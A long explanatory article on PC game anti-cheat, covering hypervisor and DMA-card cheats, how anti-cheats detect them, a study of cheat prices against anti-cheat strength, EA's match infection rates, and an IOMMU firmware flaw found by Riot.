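Programs use virtual addresses, which Windows' tables translate, in pages of 4 kilobytes, into locations in main memory. Under a hypervisor, Windows is a guest and treats its allotment of the real memory as main memory. The hypervisor has a second set of tables that translate the guest's locations into real ones. If the game stores an opponent's position on virtual page 700, Windows' tables might translate this to page 12 of the allotment, and the hypervisor's tables might translate page 12 to page 5,012 of the real memory. The processor does both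 translations whenever the game uses the position, but Windows has access only to the first.

A cheat working through the hypervisor can follow the same route. It finds the tables that Windows keeps for the game, looks up page 700, translates the result again and reads the position from page 5,012. It leaves no code in Windows and does not need a handle to the game, a driver or a thread in the game's process, so an anti-cheat in Windows can check every handle, driver and thread correctly and still find nothing. A cheat developer can often reuse other developers' work to find the bytes that contain the position.

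The hypervisor can also change its own tables so that any access to a chosen page pauses Windows and hands control to the hypervisor. The cheat then detects a change as soon as it happens, without reading the memory repeatedly.

Some cheats insert a thin hypervisor beneath an existing copy of Windows and leave Windows in control of most of the hardware. This avoids the work of setting up a virtual machine, but the program that draws the opponents' outlines usually still runs in Windows, where the anti-cheat can find it. Other cheats put Windows and the game in a full virtual machine and run on the host, the operating system outside it. One reason Mirageofpenguins gives for not supporting League of Legends on Linux is that a cheat on the host could read or change the game without Vanguard detecting it. Riot counted just over 800 Linux users in a day and decided supporting them was not worth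 the risk.

### How anti-cheats look for a hypervisor

An anti-cheat can't inspect the cheat directly, but it can look for signs of a hypervisor. Certain instructions always transfer control to the hypervisor if one is running. One of them returns the processor's identity and features. Normally the processor returns them directly, but under a hypervisor it has to pause Windows, switch to the hypervisor, wait for it to prepare the result and switch back.

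When a hypervisor intercepts an instruction, the instruction takes longer to run. To detect this delay, the anti-cheat reads the processor's cycle counter before and after the instruction. If the instruction normally takes 100 cycles and the interception adds 1,200, to use invented figures, a difference of 1,300 between the readings reveals the hypervisor. *VIC* (Karkallis and Blasco Alís, 2025) cites researchers who found this test in both BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat in 2020.

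But the hypervisor can also control the counter that Windows reads, so it can subtract the 1,200 cycles and show Windows a reading of 100. Karkallis and Blasco Alís mention a proposal by Tuzel and colleagues to make this harder by using a separate timer in the PC. That timer is less precise than the cycle counter, but a hypervisor that falsifies it risks disturbing sound and video, which a player would notice. The anti-cheat can make up for the lower precision by repeating the instruction. With the invented figures above, 10,000 repetitions would add 12 million cycles, or four milliseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor.

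BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat also use a cruder test, which Dorner and Klausner describe. The software sleeps for one second and then checks how far the game's clock has advanced. BattlEye reports the player if the clock has advanced more than 1.2 seconds. The test mainly catches cheats that speed up the game, and it would catch a virtual machine only if the machine were very slow.

Other tests check for results that a real processor would not produce. Easy Anti-Cheat runs an instruction that reads a hypervisor's internal records. On an ordinary PC, the processor rejects it with an error. If the instruction succeeds, Easy Anti-Cheat treats the PC as a virtual machine and does not let the game start. A carefully written hypervisor returns the error, but the anti-cheat's developers can still detect it if they find one such detail that its author got wrong. The author can then correct the mistake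 and send the new version to all his customers.

Even a reliable test for hypervisors would flag some honest players. Windows uses Microsoft's own hypervisor for memory integrity and for WSL-2, a feature that lets programmers run Linux programs on a Windows PC, so the processor takes the detour every time on computers that use either one. FACEIT AC avoided the ambiguity by making players turn off Microsoft's hypervisor, which meant giving up both features. An anti-cheat that accepts Microsoft's hypervisor lets players keep them, but a cheat developer can then try to make his own hypervisor look like Microsoft's.

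Ideally, the anti-cheat would detect that the hypervisor is being used to spy on the game, and Tuzel and colleagues have proposed tests for this. Traps are a promising sign because each one pauses Windows. A cheat that only reads memory occasionally can do so while Windows keeps running, which leaves much less to measure.

### An experiment with three games

Karkallis and Blasco Alís built cheats of this kind to test whether they worked in real games. They installed an unmodified copy of Windows 10 in a virtual machine and ran the cheats on the host. Their radar showed opponents on a small map. Their wallhack drew a box around each opponent, using the player's camera position to convert the opponent's location in the game into a point on the screen. Both appeared in a window on the host, where the anti-cheat could not inspect them. A third cheat, a triggerbot, fired whenever an opponent was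 in the crosshair. It sent clicks through the virtual machine's emulated mouse, and they looked the same to Windows as clicks from a real mouse.

The researchers chose Team Fortress 2, Black Squad and Fortnite. Team Fortress 2 used Valve Anti-Cheat, and Black Squad used BattlEye. Fortnite used BattlEye, Easy Anti-Cheat and Byfron, which makes the game's code difficult to analyse. The paper's total of five anti-cheats counts BattlEye twice.

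None of the test accounts was banned, although Karkallis and Blasco Alís had done nothing to hide the virtual machine. They used each cheat for at least an hour and then waited several weeks, which is a short trial because companies often delay bans on purpose. They also tested on private servers where they could. In public matches they left before they could affect the result, and they aimed the triggerbot to miss so that anti-cheat that analyses players' behaviour on the server would not detect it. Such anti-cheat therefore had little evidence of cheating to analyse.

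They informed the three developers in December 2022. Fortnite's team asked them to play with the cheats at agreed times so that it could collect data, and later stopped the game from starting in a virtual machine. If such a simple change was enough, the anti-cheats could probably have recognised the virtual machine all along, and Fortnite had let it through. The experiment shows that these anti-cheats missed or tolerated a visible virtual machine in 2022, but not how well a hidden one would evade an anti-cheat designed to find it.

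Some of the other defences that Karkallis and Blasco Alís propose aim to overload the traps. A trap covers a whole page, so it goes off whenever the game touches anything on that page, even if the value the cheat wants has not changed. In Team Fortress 2, this produced hundreds of useless interruptions a second, and the version of the triggerbot that used a trap cut the game's frame rate from 60 a second to 5. A developer can deliberately cause the same problem by storing important values on pages of 2 megabytes, 512 times the usual size, or next to code that runs constantly. Newer Intel processors weaken this defence because they let a hypervisor watch as little as 128 bytes. The defence also has no effect on cheats that read the values at intervals, as most of those in the experiment did.

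Encrypting the whole virtual machine would be a more complete solution, because the host could no longer make sense of what it read. When Karkallis and Blasco Alís wrote their paper, the processors that could do this were made for servers and not found in gaming PCs. Statistical checks on the game server remain possible whatever the cheat runs on. They can limit a triggerbot, because its user has to stay within what a very good player could do. They are less useful against a radar, because its user still aims and fires.

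### Whether games run well enough in a virtual machine

Collins and colleagues argued in 2024 that the graphics of demanding games make full virtualisation impractical for cheaters. Karkallis and Blasco Alís's experiment seems to contradict this, since they report a "negligible impact" on performance. In Team Fortress 2, the average stayed at 60 frames a second with the radar and fell to 57 with either the wallhack or the ordinary triggerbot. In Black Squad, the wallhack lowered the average from 60 to 50. That drop is more than negligible in a shooter, but a cheater might accept it to see through walls.

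Karkallis and Blasco Alís measured the cheats' effect on performance by comparing a virtual machine running the cheats with the same virtual machine without them. They did not compare it with Windows running directly on the laptop, so their figures don't show how much virtualisation itself slows the games. Fortnite, the most demanding of the three games, averaged only 25 frames a second before they switched on any cheat. They counted anything above 15 as smooth, but few competitive players would agree.

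The laptop may have caused much of the drop in frame rate, since it had a two-core processor and no separate graphics card. On a desktop PC, the owner can give the virtual machine direct control of a graphics card, which avoids most of the work of emulating one. Karkallis and Blasco Alís expect this to remove the drops in frame rate, but they could not test it on their laptop. They therefore disproved the claim for an old game and for a newer one on low settings, but did not settle it for the games Collins and colleagues presumably had in mind. The objection also does not apply to a thin hypervisor, which can let Windows control the graphics card.

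Setting up such a system may put off more buyers than the frame rate. Buyers used to downloading a cheat and clicking on it would first have to install another operating system, the hypervisor and a second copy of Windows. Karkallis and Blasco Alís suggest that sellers could instead rent out virtual machines over the internet with the cheat already running. Customers would still risk their accounts but not their hardware, since a hardware ban would apply to the seller's machine. They would also have to play over a video stream, and the delay could reduce the advantage the cheat gives them.

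Koskinas's breakdown of the cheats that Riot caught in Valorant and League of Legends suggests that few players use hypervisor cheats. It has separate categories for kernel cheats, bootkits and cheats that use expansion cards, but none for hypervisors. However, Riot may count hypervisor cheats in another category, and the breakdown cannot include any that Vanguard failed to detect.

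## 2023 to 2024: what stronger anti-cheat did to the price and reliability of cheats

Riot's own figures for League of Legends leave the effect of loading at boot unclear. Cheat sellers' advertisements provide another kind of evidence, since they list what a cheat costs and whether it currently works. If an anti-cheat makes cheats harder to develop and maintain, as Riot intends, cheats for that game should cost more and break more often. Collins and colleagues tested this, mostly with data from late 2023, by measuring the strength of the anti-cheat in 11 popular shooters and comparing it with the price and reliability of the cheats on sale.

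### Eighty shops

The researchers found about 20 cheat-selling sites through web searches, then used a traffic-measuring service to look for similar sites until they found no new ones. They excluded sites with fewer than 5,000 visits a month and sites in China and South Korea, where the law on cheats is different. That left 80 sites, mostly in Europe and North America.

These sites work like ordinary online shops. Customers subscribe for anything from a day to three months, pay by card, PayPal or cryptocurrency, and leave reviews. Almost every product combines a wallhack with an aimbot. Collins and colleagues found no sign of scams or malware on the popular sites, probably because sellers earn more from a regular subscription than from a single fraud. Cheats were on sale for all 11 games, and a month's access cost between about $10 and $240.

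Sellers can trade this openly because few countries forbid it. South Korea and China have laws against cheat software, but elsewhere game companies have mostly had to sue for copyright infringement, with mixed results. Blizzard lost a copyright case against one seller in Germany, then won $8 million in the United States when the same seller did not defend itself. That seller closed. Bungie, the maker of Destiny 2, won $6.7 million from another seller, but a different judge dismissed its copyright claims against a third. Every seller that Bungie had sued was still in business in 2024, although only one still offered a cheat for Destiny 2. A lawsuit may therefore protect the company that brings it without stopping the seller from offering cheats for other companies' games.

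### From visits to revenue

The sellers publish no accounts, so Collins and colleagues estimated their income from the traffic to each site:

monthly revenue = monthly visits × share of visits that end in a purchase × average price of a 30-day cheat.

They assumed that 0.7% to 4% of visits end in a purchase, a general figure for online shops. One site had 115,353 visits a month and an average price of $54. At 0.7%, that is about 807 buyers and $43,600 in revenue a month. At 4%, it is about 4,614 buyers and $249,200. For all 80 sites, the estimate is 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month and $12.8 million to $73.2 million in revenue a year.

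That range reflects only uncertainty in the conversion rate, since 4% is 5.7 times 0.7% and $73.2 million is 5.7 times $12.8 million. It doesn't account for errors in the traffic figures or for customers who buy a single day and pay much less than the 30-day price. The visits also include subscribers returning to check whether their cheat is working, which could inflate the estimate. On the other hand, the total omits cheats sold through forums or on Asian sites, or given away free.

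In one of Bungie's lawsuits, a payment company produced records under subpoena showing that one seller had sold 5,848 cheats for Destiny 2 in 19 months. The traffic model's upper estimate would have been 3,699, more than a third too low. The records cover only one seller and one game, and many of the sales may have been for a day or a week of access, so they reveal little about total revenue. But they do suggest that the model doesn't overestimate the number of sales.

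The researchers' second check used two sellers' communities on the chat service Discord. In the first, they counted 1,681 customers online, and the paper gives the model's range for that site as 1,045 to 5,971. However, the 197,463 monthly visits in the paper's own table would give a range of 1,382 to 7,899. The paper repeats the range of 1,045 to 5,971 for the second site, but that site's 31,100 visits would give 218 to 1,244. Its 1,188 customers on Discord still fall within this range, close to the upper limit.

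Later estimates have been less careful. Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025), in *Watching the Watchers*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gave only the upper figure of 174,000 users and said the top sites made about $5 million a year. Intorqa, a game security firm, values cheat subscriptions worldwide at $3.5 billion and related services at another $5 billion, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026). Those services include tools that disguise a computer's serial numbers to get around hardware bans. Intorqa's figure for subscriptions alone is nearly 50 times the upper estimate for the 80 sites. Some of the difference must come from its wider coverage, but Intorqa also sells protection against cheats and benefits when the problem looks large.

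### Fourteen tests

To compare the anti-cheats, Collins and colleagues wrote small experiments that each tried one thing a cheat might do. For ethical reasons, they did not buy real cheats and run them against other players.

Two of the 14 tests checked whether the company bans cheaters' accounts and which serial numbers it collects for hardware bans. Another changed one of the game's files. Three inserted harmless code into the running game by different methods. The researchers also measured how thoroughly the developer had scrambled the game's main file, attached a debugger (a tool for stopping a program and examining it step by step), and opened two programs that cheat developers commonly use.

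The last four tests dealt with the kernel. In the first, the researchers started Windows in test mode. In the second, they played with a well-known vulnerable signed driver loaded. In the third, they used that driver to put their own code into the kernel during a game. In the fourth and hardest, they inserted the code and unloaded the driver before starting the game.

The researchers ran each experiment in the game's menu and again during play, and gave the anti-cheat up to two full matches to respond. An attempt counted as prevented if it failed outright, or if the game crashed or banned the account in the same session. For some games, they could not get themselves banned even with their "best efforts", and relied on the company's statement that it bans cheaters.

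Valorant and Fortnite did best, with full or partial protection against everything the researchers tried. Valorant ranked first because its punishments were harsher. Six games ranked in the middle, and the two Valve games and Battlefield 1 came last. Battlefield 1 served as a control because it has no separate anti-cheat on the player's computer and relies on statistical checks on the server.

A kernel driver did not guarantee a high ranking. Call of Duty: Warzone had one, but its anti-cheat failed all four kernel tests. Overwatch 2 had no kernel driver but ranked above Warzone and Apex Legends, partly because it banned accounts for simple attempts to insert code.

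### Price and uptime

Collins and colleagues collected the price of each cheat from 21 of the sites. To measure reliability, they spent 37 days recording the status pages on nine sites, where sellers tell customers whether a cheat is working. A cheat's uptime is the share of those 37 days during which its seller listed it as working.

| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Rank | Mean uptime | Median uptime | Cheats tracked |
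|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | kernel, from boot | 1.1 | 50% | 52.9% | 17 |
| Fortnite | kernel | 1.2 | 69.8% | 85.3% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | kernel | 2.1 | 87.7% | 100% | 9 |
| Rainbow 6 Siege | kernel | 2.2 | 83.3% | 88.6% | 16 |
| The Finals | kernel | 2.3 | 83.4% | 94.1% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | ordinary program | 2.4 | 73.8% | 100% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | kernel | 2.5 | 77.2% | 97.1% | 25 |
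| Call of Duty: Warzone | kernel | 2.6 | 72.4% | 100% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | ordinary program | 3.1 | 86.2% | 97.1% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | ordinary program | 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | mainly on the server | 3.2 | 98% | 100% | 3 |

The researchers converted the ranking into a strength score between 0.1 and 0.9 and calculated its correlation with the other measures. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, −1 means one falls steadily as the other rises, and 0 means no such relation. Anti-cheat strength correlated at 0.948 with the average price of a cheat and at −0.765 with uptime. The number of players had almost no correlation with price (−0.101), so sellers were not simply charging more for cheats for popular games.

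Collins and colleagues attribute the link between anti-cheat strength and cheat prices to development costs. Scarcity is a less likely explanation, because sellers had not abandoned the games with the strongest anti-cheats. Counting both working and broken cheats, the nine sites offered 17 for Valorant and 29 for Fortnite, which had the most of any game.

Unreliable cheats also cost more per working day. If a $60 subscription works for half of a 30-day month, the buyer pays $4 for each working day. At the average uptime of Counter-Strike 2 cheats, he would pay about $2.30. A seller can add the lost days to the subscription, but then he bears the cost.

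### How much the correlations prove

Among the six games in the middle of the ranking, stronger anti-cheat tended to go with higher cheat uptime, the opposite of the overall trend. Battlefield 2042 had the strongest anti-cheat of the six and the most reliable cheats, while Warzone had the weakest and the least reliable. The overall correlation therefore depends on the difference between the top two games and the bottom three. In that bottom group, the researchers tracked only one cheat for Team Fortress 2 and three for Battlefield 1.

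Uptime also varied widely between cheats for the same game. In Overwatch 2 and Warzone, the median cheat worked for the whole 37 days, but a few with long outages pulled the mean below 75%. Every game except Rainbow 6 Siege, even Valorant, had at least one cheat with 100% uptime. If the sellers were telling the truth, a buyer who checked the status pages and picked well could have cheated without interruption.

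Sellers have an incentive to list a broken cheat as working, although bad reviews may keep them fairly honest. They may also not know that a cheat is unsafe. Because bans are delayed, a seller can list a cheat as working when its users are already due to lose their accounts. Uptime therefore does not directly measure the chance of being caught, which may matter more to a buyer than a few days without a working cheat.

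Game updates also cause some of the downtime, because they can move data in memory and break a cheat by accident. When The Finals released a small update, half of the cheats the researchers were tracking for it went down within a day. A few days later, a larger update that also changed the anti-cheat policy took five cheats offline for two to seven days. The timing is good evidence that updates disrupt cheats, but a game with a weak anti-cheat could get some of the same benefit by updating often.

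With only 11 games, chance is also a concern. Collins and colleagues call any correlation above 0.5 significant, a threshold they chose themselves without running a statistical test. For 11 unrelated pairs of numbers, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 12% of the time. Their two main results would pass a conventional test, but the 95% interval for uptime runs from about −0.30 to −0.94, so the true relation could be fairly weak. Even this calculation overstates the certainty of the results because it treats the games as independent, although three used Easy Anti-Cheat, two used BattlEye and two used Valve Anti-Cheat.

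The correlation with price is less likely to be an accident, but it is a correlation between averages. The researchers averaged the prices for each game because differences between sites obscured the pattern in individual prices. The busiest site charged no more than $19.59 for a month, while another charged up to $254.28. If the cheap sites mostly avoid Valorant, the average price of a Valorant cheat would be high partly because only expensive sellers offer one. Comparing prices for different games at the same seller would deal with this, and the researchers have published the data needed to do so.

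Two other values in the paper's correlation table must be wrong. One is the correlation of 0.443 between price and the age of the game. Price correlates almost perfectly with anti-cheat strength, and strength has a correlation of −0.297 with age, so the correlation between price and age cannot be above about 0.02. The other value, −0.398 between price and the number of cheats available, is impossible for the same reason. Reversing both signs would make the table consistent without changing the main results.

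The strength score combines detection with the severity of the punishment, so part of what Collins and colleagues call technical sturdiness is company policy. It also omits recognition of known cheats and server-side analysis of players' behaviour, which puts Counter-Strike 2 and Battlefield 1 at a disadvantage. The study left out cheats that need special hardware, so it could not show whether cheaters responded to Valorant's defences by stopping or by buying that hardware.

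In the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*, Tom Chothia, one of the researchers, concluded that cheaters pay much more where the defences are stronger. That is true of the average prices, but nobody has yet shown that stronger anti-cheat caused the difference. A company may invest more in anti-cheat for a game whose players take competition seriously, and those players may also be willing to pay more for a cheat. Chothia also concluded that Windows protects its kernel less well than many people thought, because every game had cheats on sale, and this is hard to dispute for ordinary PCs.

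### What the game companies count

Only the game companies have the data to estimate how often a player will meet a cheater, which cannot be inferred from cheat prices. EA, the publisher of Battlefield 6, has released more of this data than most, but all its figures are self-reported.

EA's main measure is the match infection rate, the percentage of matches in which at least one cheater affected play. In a November 2025 forum post titled *Battlefield 6*, EA_Leeuw says the company prefers this to the number of bans, because a ban does not help the players whose match the cheater has already spoiled. The rate averaged about 2% in the week after Battlefield 6 was released in October 2025.

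EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), the report for January, explains that the rate includes both confirmed cheaters, whom EA bans, and suspected ones. EA bases its suspicions on signals too weak to justify a ban by themselves, such as player reports and gameplay footage on social media. PC Gamer, in *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works*, had asked how a company could count cheaters it had not found, and was only partly satisfied by this answer. Counting suspects helps, but the total still omits careful wallhack users who arouse no suspicion, and it may include some players who are just good.

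EA revises the rate as it learns more. It later lowered the rate for 31 December from 3.09% to 2.28% and raised the rate for the start of June from 5.09% to 5.52%. The table shows the rates as EA published them in each month's report. It also shows how many times Javelin, EA's kernel anti-cheat, blocked an attempt to cheat or tamper with the game.

| Month | Rate at start | Rate at end | Attempts blocked |
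|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.53% | 3.09% | 580,389 |
| January 2026 | 2.38% | 3.60% | 384,918 |
| April 2026 | 2.39% | 4.68% | 168,568 |
| June 2026 | 5.52% | 6.59% | 226,592 |

The December figures come from PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6's Javelin anti-cheat stopped over 580,000 cheating attempts*, and the others from EA. If cheaters turn up in matches at random, a player would have about an 18% chance of meeting at least one in ten matches at a rate of 2%, and about a 49% chance at 6.59%.

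A rising rate does not always mean that more people are cheating. EA attributed part of January's increase to six "stealth" cheats that it had just learned to detect, so better detection raised the rate. For June, EA explained that it had begun warning players that they would soon need a TPM but was not yet turning anyone away, and that it accepted a slightly higher rate in the meantime. Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74% Before Ending at 4.76%*, reports that the rate was lower by the end of July. It fell to 2.89% on 25 August and was back up to 3.24% six days later, according to Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*.

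The number of blocked attempts is even harder to interpret. It was highest in December, when the infection rate was low, and far lower in April and June, when the rate was higher. Fewer blocked attempts could mean that people had given up cheating, that they were getting past Javelin, or that fewer people were playing. The count rose again in September, to 439,945 (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*).

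EA also tracks cheat programs, devices and sellers. In November 2025, it said that 183 of the 190 it was tracking had announced some kind of trouble. In June 2026, the figure was 107 of 112. The share stayed close to 96% while the infection rate roughly tripled, so it is a poor measure of how many people can cheat. EA counts a seller as disrupted if a single feature fails or the seller posts a warning about detection, even if the cheat works for the rest of the month.

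Riot's figure for League of Legends, one ranked game in 200 with a scripter, is much lower than any of these rates, but the two companies measure different things. Riot's figure covers only scripting in ranked games. Match size also affects the comparison. If 2% of 64-player matches contain a cheater, about one player in 3,200 is cheating, whereas the same rate in ten-player matches would mean about one in 500.

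Apex Legends, another EA game, replaced Easy Anti-Cheat with Javelin in autumn 2026. In the first week, Javelin blocked 265,550 attempts and EA banned 12,969 accounts, according to GamerHeadlines' *Apex Legends Javelin Anticheat Stops 265,550 Attempts* (2026). That is about 20 attempts for every ban, so the number of attempts doesn't measure how many people were cheating. *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that two months after the change, EA was banning 51% more cheaters than under Easy Anti-Cheat. Javelin may be catching cheaters whom Easy Anti-Cheat missed, but more cheating would also lead to more bans.

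Apex Legends' switch of anti-cheat could test the link between anti-cheat strength and cheat prices better than a comparison of 11 games, because the game and most of its players stayed the same. A lasting rise in the price of its cheats after the switch would be hard to explain by the game's popularity or age. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of prices before and after the switch, or any independent survey of cheat prices since 2023.

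## 2016 to 2026: expansion cards that read the game's memory

Collins and colleagues left cheats that need special hardware out of their price survey. The best known of these use an expansion card that the cheater plugs into his gaming PC. The card copies the game's memory to a second computer, where the cheat runs. The gaming PC needs no cheat software, so an anti-cheat can search every process, driver and thread on it without finding the cheat.

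### How a card reads the game

PCs let devices read and write main memory directly because this makes the PC faster. Without direct memory access (DMA), the processor has to move every piece of data between a device and main memory. Yao, Zimmer and Zeng of Intel explain in *A Tour Beyond BIOS* that bypassing the processor is far more efficient. When a game loads a new map, for example, the drive writes the data straight into main memory while the processor does other work.

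Most expansion cards connect through PCI Express (PCIe). To read memory, a card sends a request containing an address, and the PC's hardware returns the bytes stored there. The processor runs no instruction for this read, so a software check is no use, as Yao and colleagues point out. A kernel anti-cheat can remove the access rights from a program's handle to the game, but the card doesn't need a handle to read the game's memory.

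The card uses physical addresses, but the game uses virtual ones. Windows keeps the tables that translate between them in main memory, so the card can read the tables too. The second computer can then find an opponent's position the same way a cheat on a hypervisor does, and have the card request the page that contains it.

A card does not need to be fast to read a game's memory usefully. A board from 2017 could copy 75 megabytes a second. At that rate, copying 16 gigabytes of memory takes more than three and a half minutes, which is useless during a match, but copying a 4-kilobyte page takes only about 55 microseconds. If the game draws 60 frames a second, the card can copy about 300 pages per frame, ignoring the delay between requests, and a cheat that knows where to look needs far fewer.

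The second computer can be a laptop or mini-PC connected to the card by USB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Valorant anti-cheat update soft-bricks $6,000 cheating hardware*. It can show opponents on its screen. An aimbot also has to send movements back to the gaming PC, usually through a device that imitates a mouse. The card could write to the game's memory instead, but the anti-cheat might detect the changed bytes.

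### From research tool to a $5,900 card

Defenders had used the same arrangement to catch rootkits. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016) describes Copilot, a system that reads the kernel's memory by DMA and displays it on another machine. A rootkit in the kernel can falsify the data that programs on its own computer receive, but not the data that the card reads. Like the rootkit, a game's anti-cheat runs in the kernel and can't control what the card copies.

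The survey mentions two drawbacks of this method for defenders. A system that only reads memory can detect a rootkit but cannot stop it, and it cannot see the processor's registers, which hold the values currently in use. Neither drawback matters much for a wallhack, which only has to read positions kept in main memory.

Attackers had used DMA before, first through FireWire, an older connector for external devices, and later through experimental PCIe boards. The Swedish researcher Ulf Frisk made the method much easier to use with PCILeech, an open-source toolkit that he presented at the hacker conference DEF CON on 5 August 2016. The talk's abstract, *Direct Memory Attack the Kernel* (2016), advertised it as a way to take control of operating systems and defeat disk encryption with "a $100 piece of hardware". PCILeech has since become useful for memory forensics, the examination of a computer's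 memory for evidence.

In a December 2017 talk, *Public FPGA based DMA Attacking*, Frisk compared two boards. The older one had cost $195 before it sold out. It copied 150 megabytes a second but used 32-bit addresses, so it could reach only 4 gigabytes of memory. The newer board was built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. It copied at half the speed but could use 64-bit addresses, which let it reach the rest of the memory. It cost $495, plus $66 for an additional part. Frisk expected a cheaper board early in 2018 and said users needed no knowledge of FPGAs.

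By 2020, Frisk was listing game cheaters among PCILeech's users, alongside researchers and governments. *Thunderhammer* (2025), a study of attacks on memory through PCIe, reports that several boards built specifically for PCILeech have been on sale. Its experiments also used a card in an external box connected to a Thunderbolt port, so a laptop without expansion slots can be a target too.

In May 2026, Notebookcheck reported a retail price of $5,900 for one card that Valorant cheaters used, more than ten times what Frisk's board cost in 2017. The electronics alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The buyer is probably also paying for the work of hiding the card from anti-cheat, and for a cheat that works with it. However, the price of one product doesn't show what most buyers of such cards pay.

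The most expensive cheats in the survey by Collins and colleagues cost $240 a month, so $5,900 would buy about two years of them. Buying a card is also a different risk, because the money is already spent if the cheat stops working, while a subscriber can cancel.

### Cards disguised as ordinary devices

When a PC starts, each PCIe device reports its manufacturer, model and device type, which Windows uses to choose a driver. The owner of an FPGA can program it to report anything, so the report does not prove what the card is. Cheat developers disguise their cards as network adapters or USB expansion cards, according to Tom's Hardware.

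A card that identifies itself as a network adapter is poorly disguised if it does nothing else a network adapter would do. *Thunderclap* (2019), a research project on malicious devices, distinguishes simple devices that only probe memory from devices that also interact with a driver. To test operating systems against the second kind, the researchers built a fake network card around a software model of a real Intel one. A cheat developer who wants a convincing disguise faces much the same task.

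An anti-cheat can check whether a device's behaviour matches its stated identity. It is suspicious if a network adapter never sends data, a storage controller has no drive attached, or a card lists features the real model lacks. As with the tests for hypervisors, the cheat developer can correct each mistake once he knows about it, and a more complete imitation leaves fewer to find. Honest players also own faulty, unused and obscure hardware, so a single oddity is weak grounds for a ban.

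The IOMMU offers a way around this guesswork, because it can restrict a device's access to memory without establishing what the device really is.

### How the IOMMU limits a device

All DMA requests from devices should pass through the IOMMU on their way to main memory. For each device, the operating system fills in a separate table of the memory pages that the device may reach. Every request carries a number identifying the device that sent it, and the IOMMU uses this number to select the right table.

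Yao and colleagues give an example in which two devices request the same address, which is in page 4 (each page is 4 kilobytes). The first device's table translates this to page 6 of real memory and the second's translates it to page 3, so neither device reaches the other's data.

Suppose the first device is a cheat card posing as a network adapter, and its table contains only that one entry. Windows has set aside page 6 for incoming network data, and the opponent's position is on page 9. When the card requests page 9, the IOMMU finds no entry for it, so it blocks the read and reports a fault. The card can successfully request only page 4, which the IOMMU translates to page 6, so it can read the network data but not the opponent's position.

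Simpler controls are too crude for this. The firmware can tell a device to stop using DMA, but a malicious device may ignore the instruction. The firmware can also block all requests at the bridge that connects several devices to the rest of the PC, but this cuts off all of them, possibly including the drive Windows starts from. Some Intel hardware can protect two regions of memory, but it applies the same rule to every device.

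Windows 10 introduced Kernel DMA Protection, which uses the IOMMU to guard against hostile devices. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection* describes the threat as a "drive-by" attack, in which a stranger plugs a device into a computer while its owner is away. If the device's driver supports the IOMMU's restrictions, Windows starts the device and confines it to its assigned memory. Otherwise, by default, Windows does not start it until an authorised user signs in or unlocks the screen.

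That rule makes sense for an office laptop, but a cheater is the authorised user and can sign in to let Windows start the card. An anti-cheat therefore needs a stricter rule than Microsoft's default.

Game companies have begun to require the IOMMU for this reason. FACEIT has required it for some players since April 2025, according to its *How can I check if I need to make any changes*. Fortnite began requiring it in all PC tournaments on 19 February 2026, TechSpot reported.

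### The moments before Windows starts

The IOMMU can only block requests once it is on. When a PC powers up, the firmware runs first, prepares the hardware and then starts loading Windows. An anti-cheat driver loads later still, even if it loads at boot. Yao and colleagues therefore say that the firmware must set up the IOMMU before other devices can reach memory.

If the IOMMU starts blocking the card too late, even a very short gap can be enough for an attack. A card that transfers 75 megabytes a second can write 7.5 megabytes in a tenth of a second, far more than a small malicious program needs. The processor may later run that program during start-up. Blocking the card afterwards does not remove the program, and the IOMMU does not restrict code that runs on the processor. Like a bootkit, the program could make changes while Windows is loading and disable the defences meant to keep it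 out.

In 2017, Frisk showed that malicious code in a PC's firmware could get around the Windows feature that protects the kernel's code. The attack works because the feature is not yet active while the firmware is loading Windows.

A cheater who uses the gap to plant a program on the gaming PC gives the anti-cheat something to find, whereas a card that only reads memory leaves no software there. But the program may already have hidden itself by the time the anti-cheat loads.

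Closing the gap takes support from both the firmware and the operating system. The security company Eclypsium (2020) wrote that this support had only recently begun to reach customers. Intel had published the first version of the paper by Yao and colleagues in January 2015, according to Firmware Security's *Intel Whitepaper updated* (2017). In the updated version, Yao and colleagues say that much of the firmware in use reported the IOMMU to the operating system, but most of it did not enable the IOMMU to protect the start-up process.

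Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* requires PC makers' firmware to isolate devices during start-up and leave the IOMMU on when Windows takes over. Until Windows has started a device's driver, the device may access only certain reserved areas of memory. If the protection is off, the firmware must record "DMA Protection Disabled" in the TPM. Windows therefore depends on the firmware both to protect the computer and to record accurately when it has not.

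### The firmware flaw that Riot found

In 2025, Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games discovered that the firmware on some motherboards reported DMA protection as active when it had failed to set up the IOMMU properly during early start-up. A malicious card could therefore read or change memory before Windows' own defences loaded, even if the owner had turned on every relevant setting. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published the case on 17 December as *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025). (UEFI is the standard for modern PC firmware.)

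The note confirms that boards from four manufacturers had the flaw. The Hacker News lists the affected boards' chipsets (their sets of supporting chips).

| Manufacturer | Vulnerability record | Affected boards |
|---|---|---|
| ASRock | CVE-2025-14304 | Intel 500, 600, 700 and 800 series |
| ASUS | CVE-2025-11901 | 13 Intel chipsets, from the Z490 to the W790 |
| Gigabyte | CVE-2025-14302 | several Intel and AMD series, including recent ones |
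| MSI | CVE-2025-14303 | Intel 600 and 700 series |

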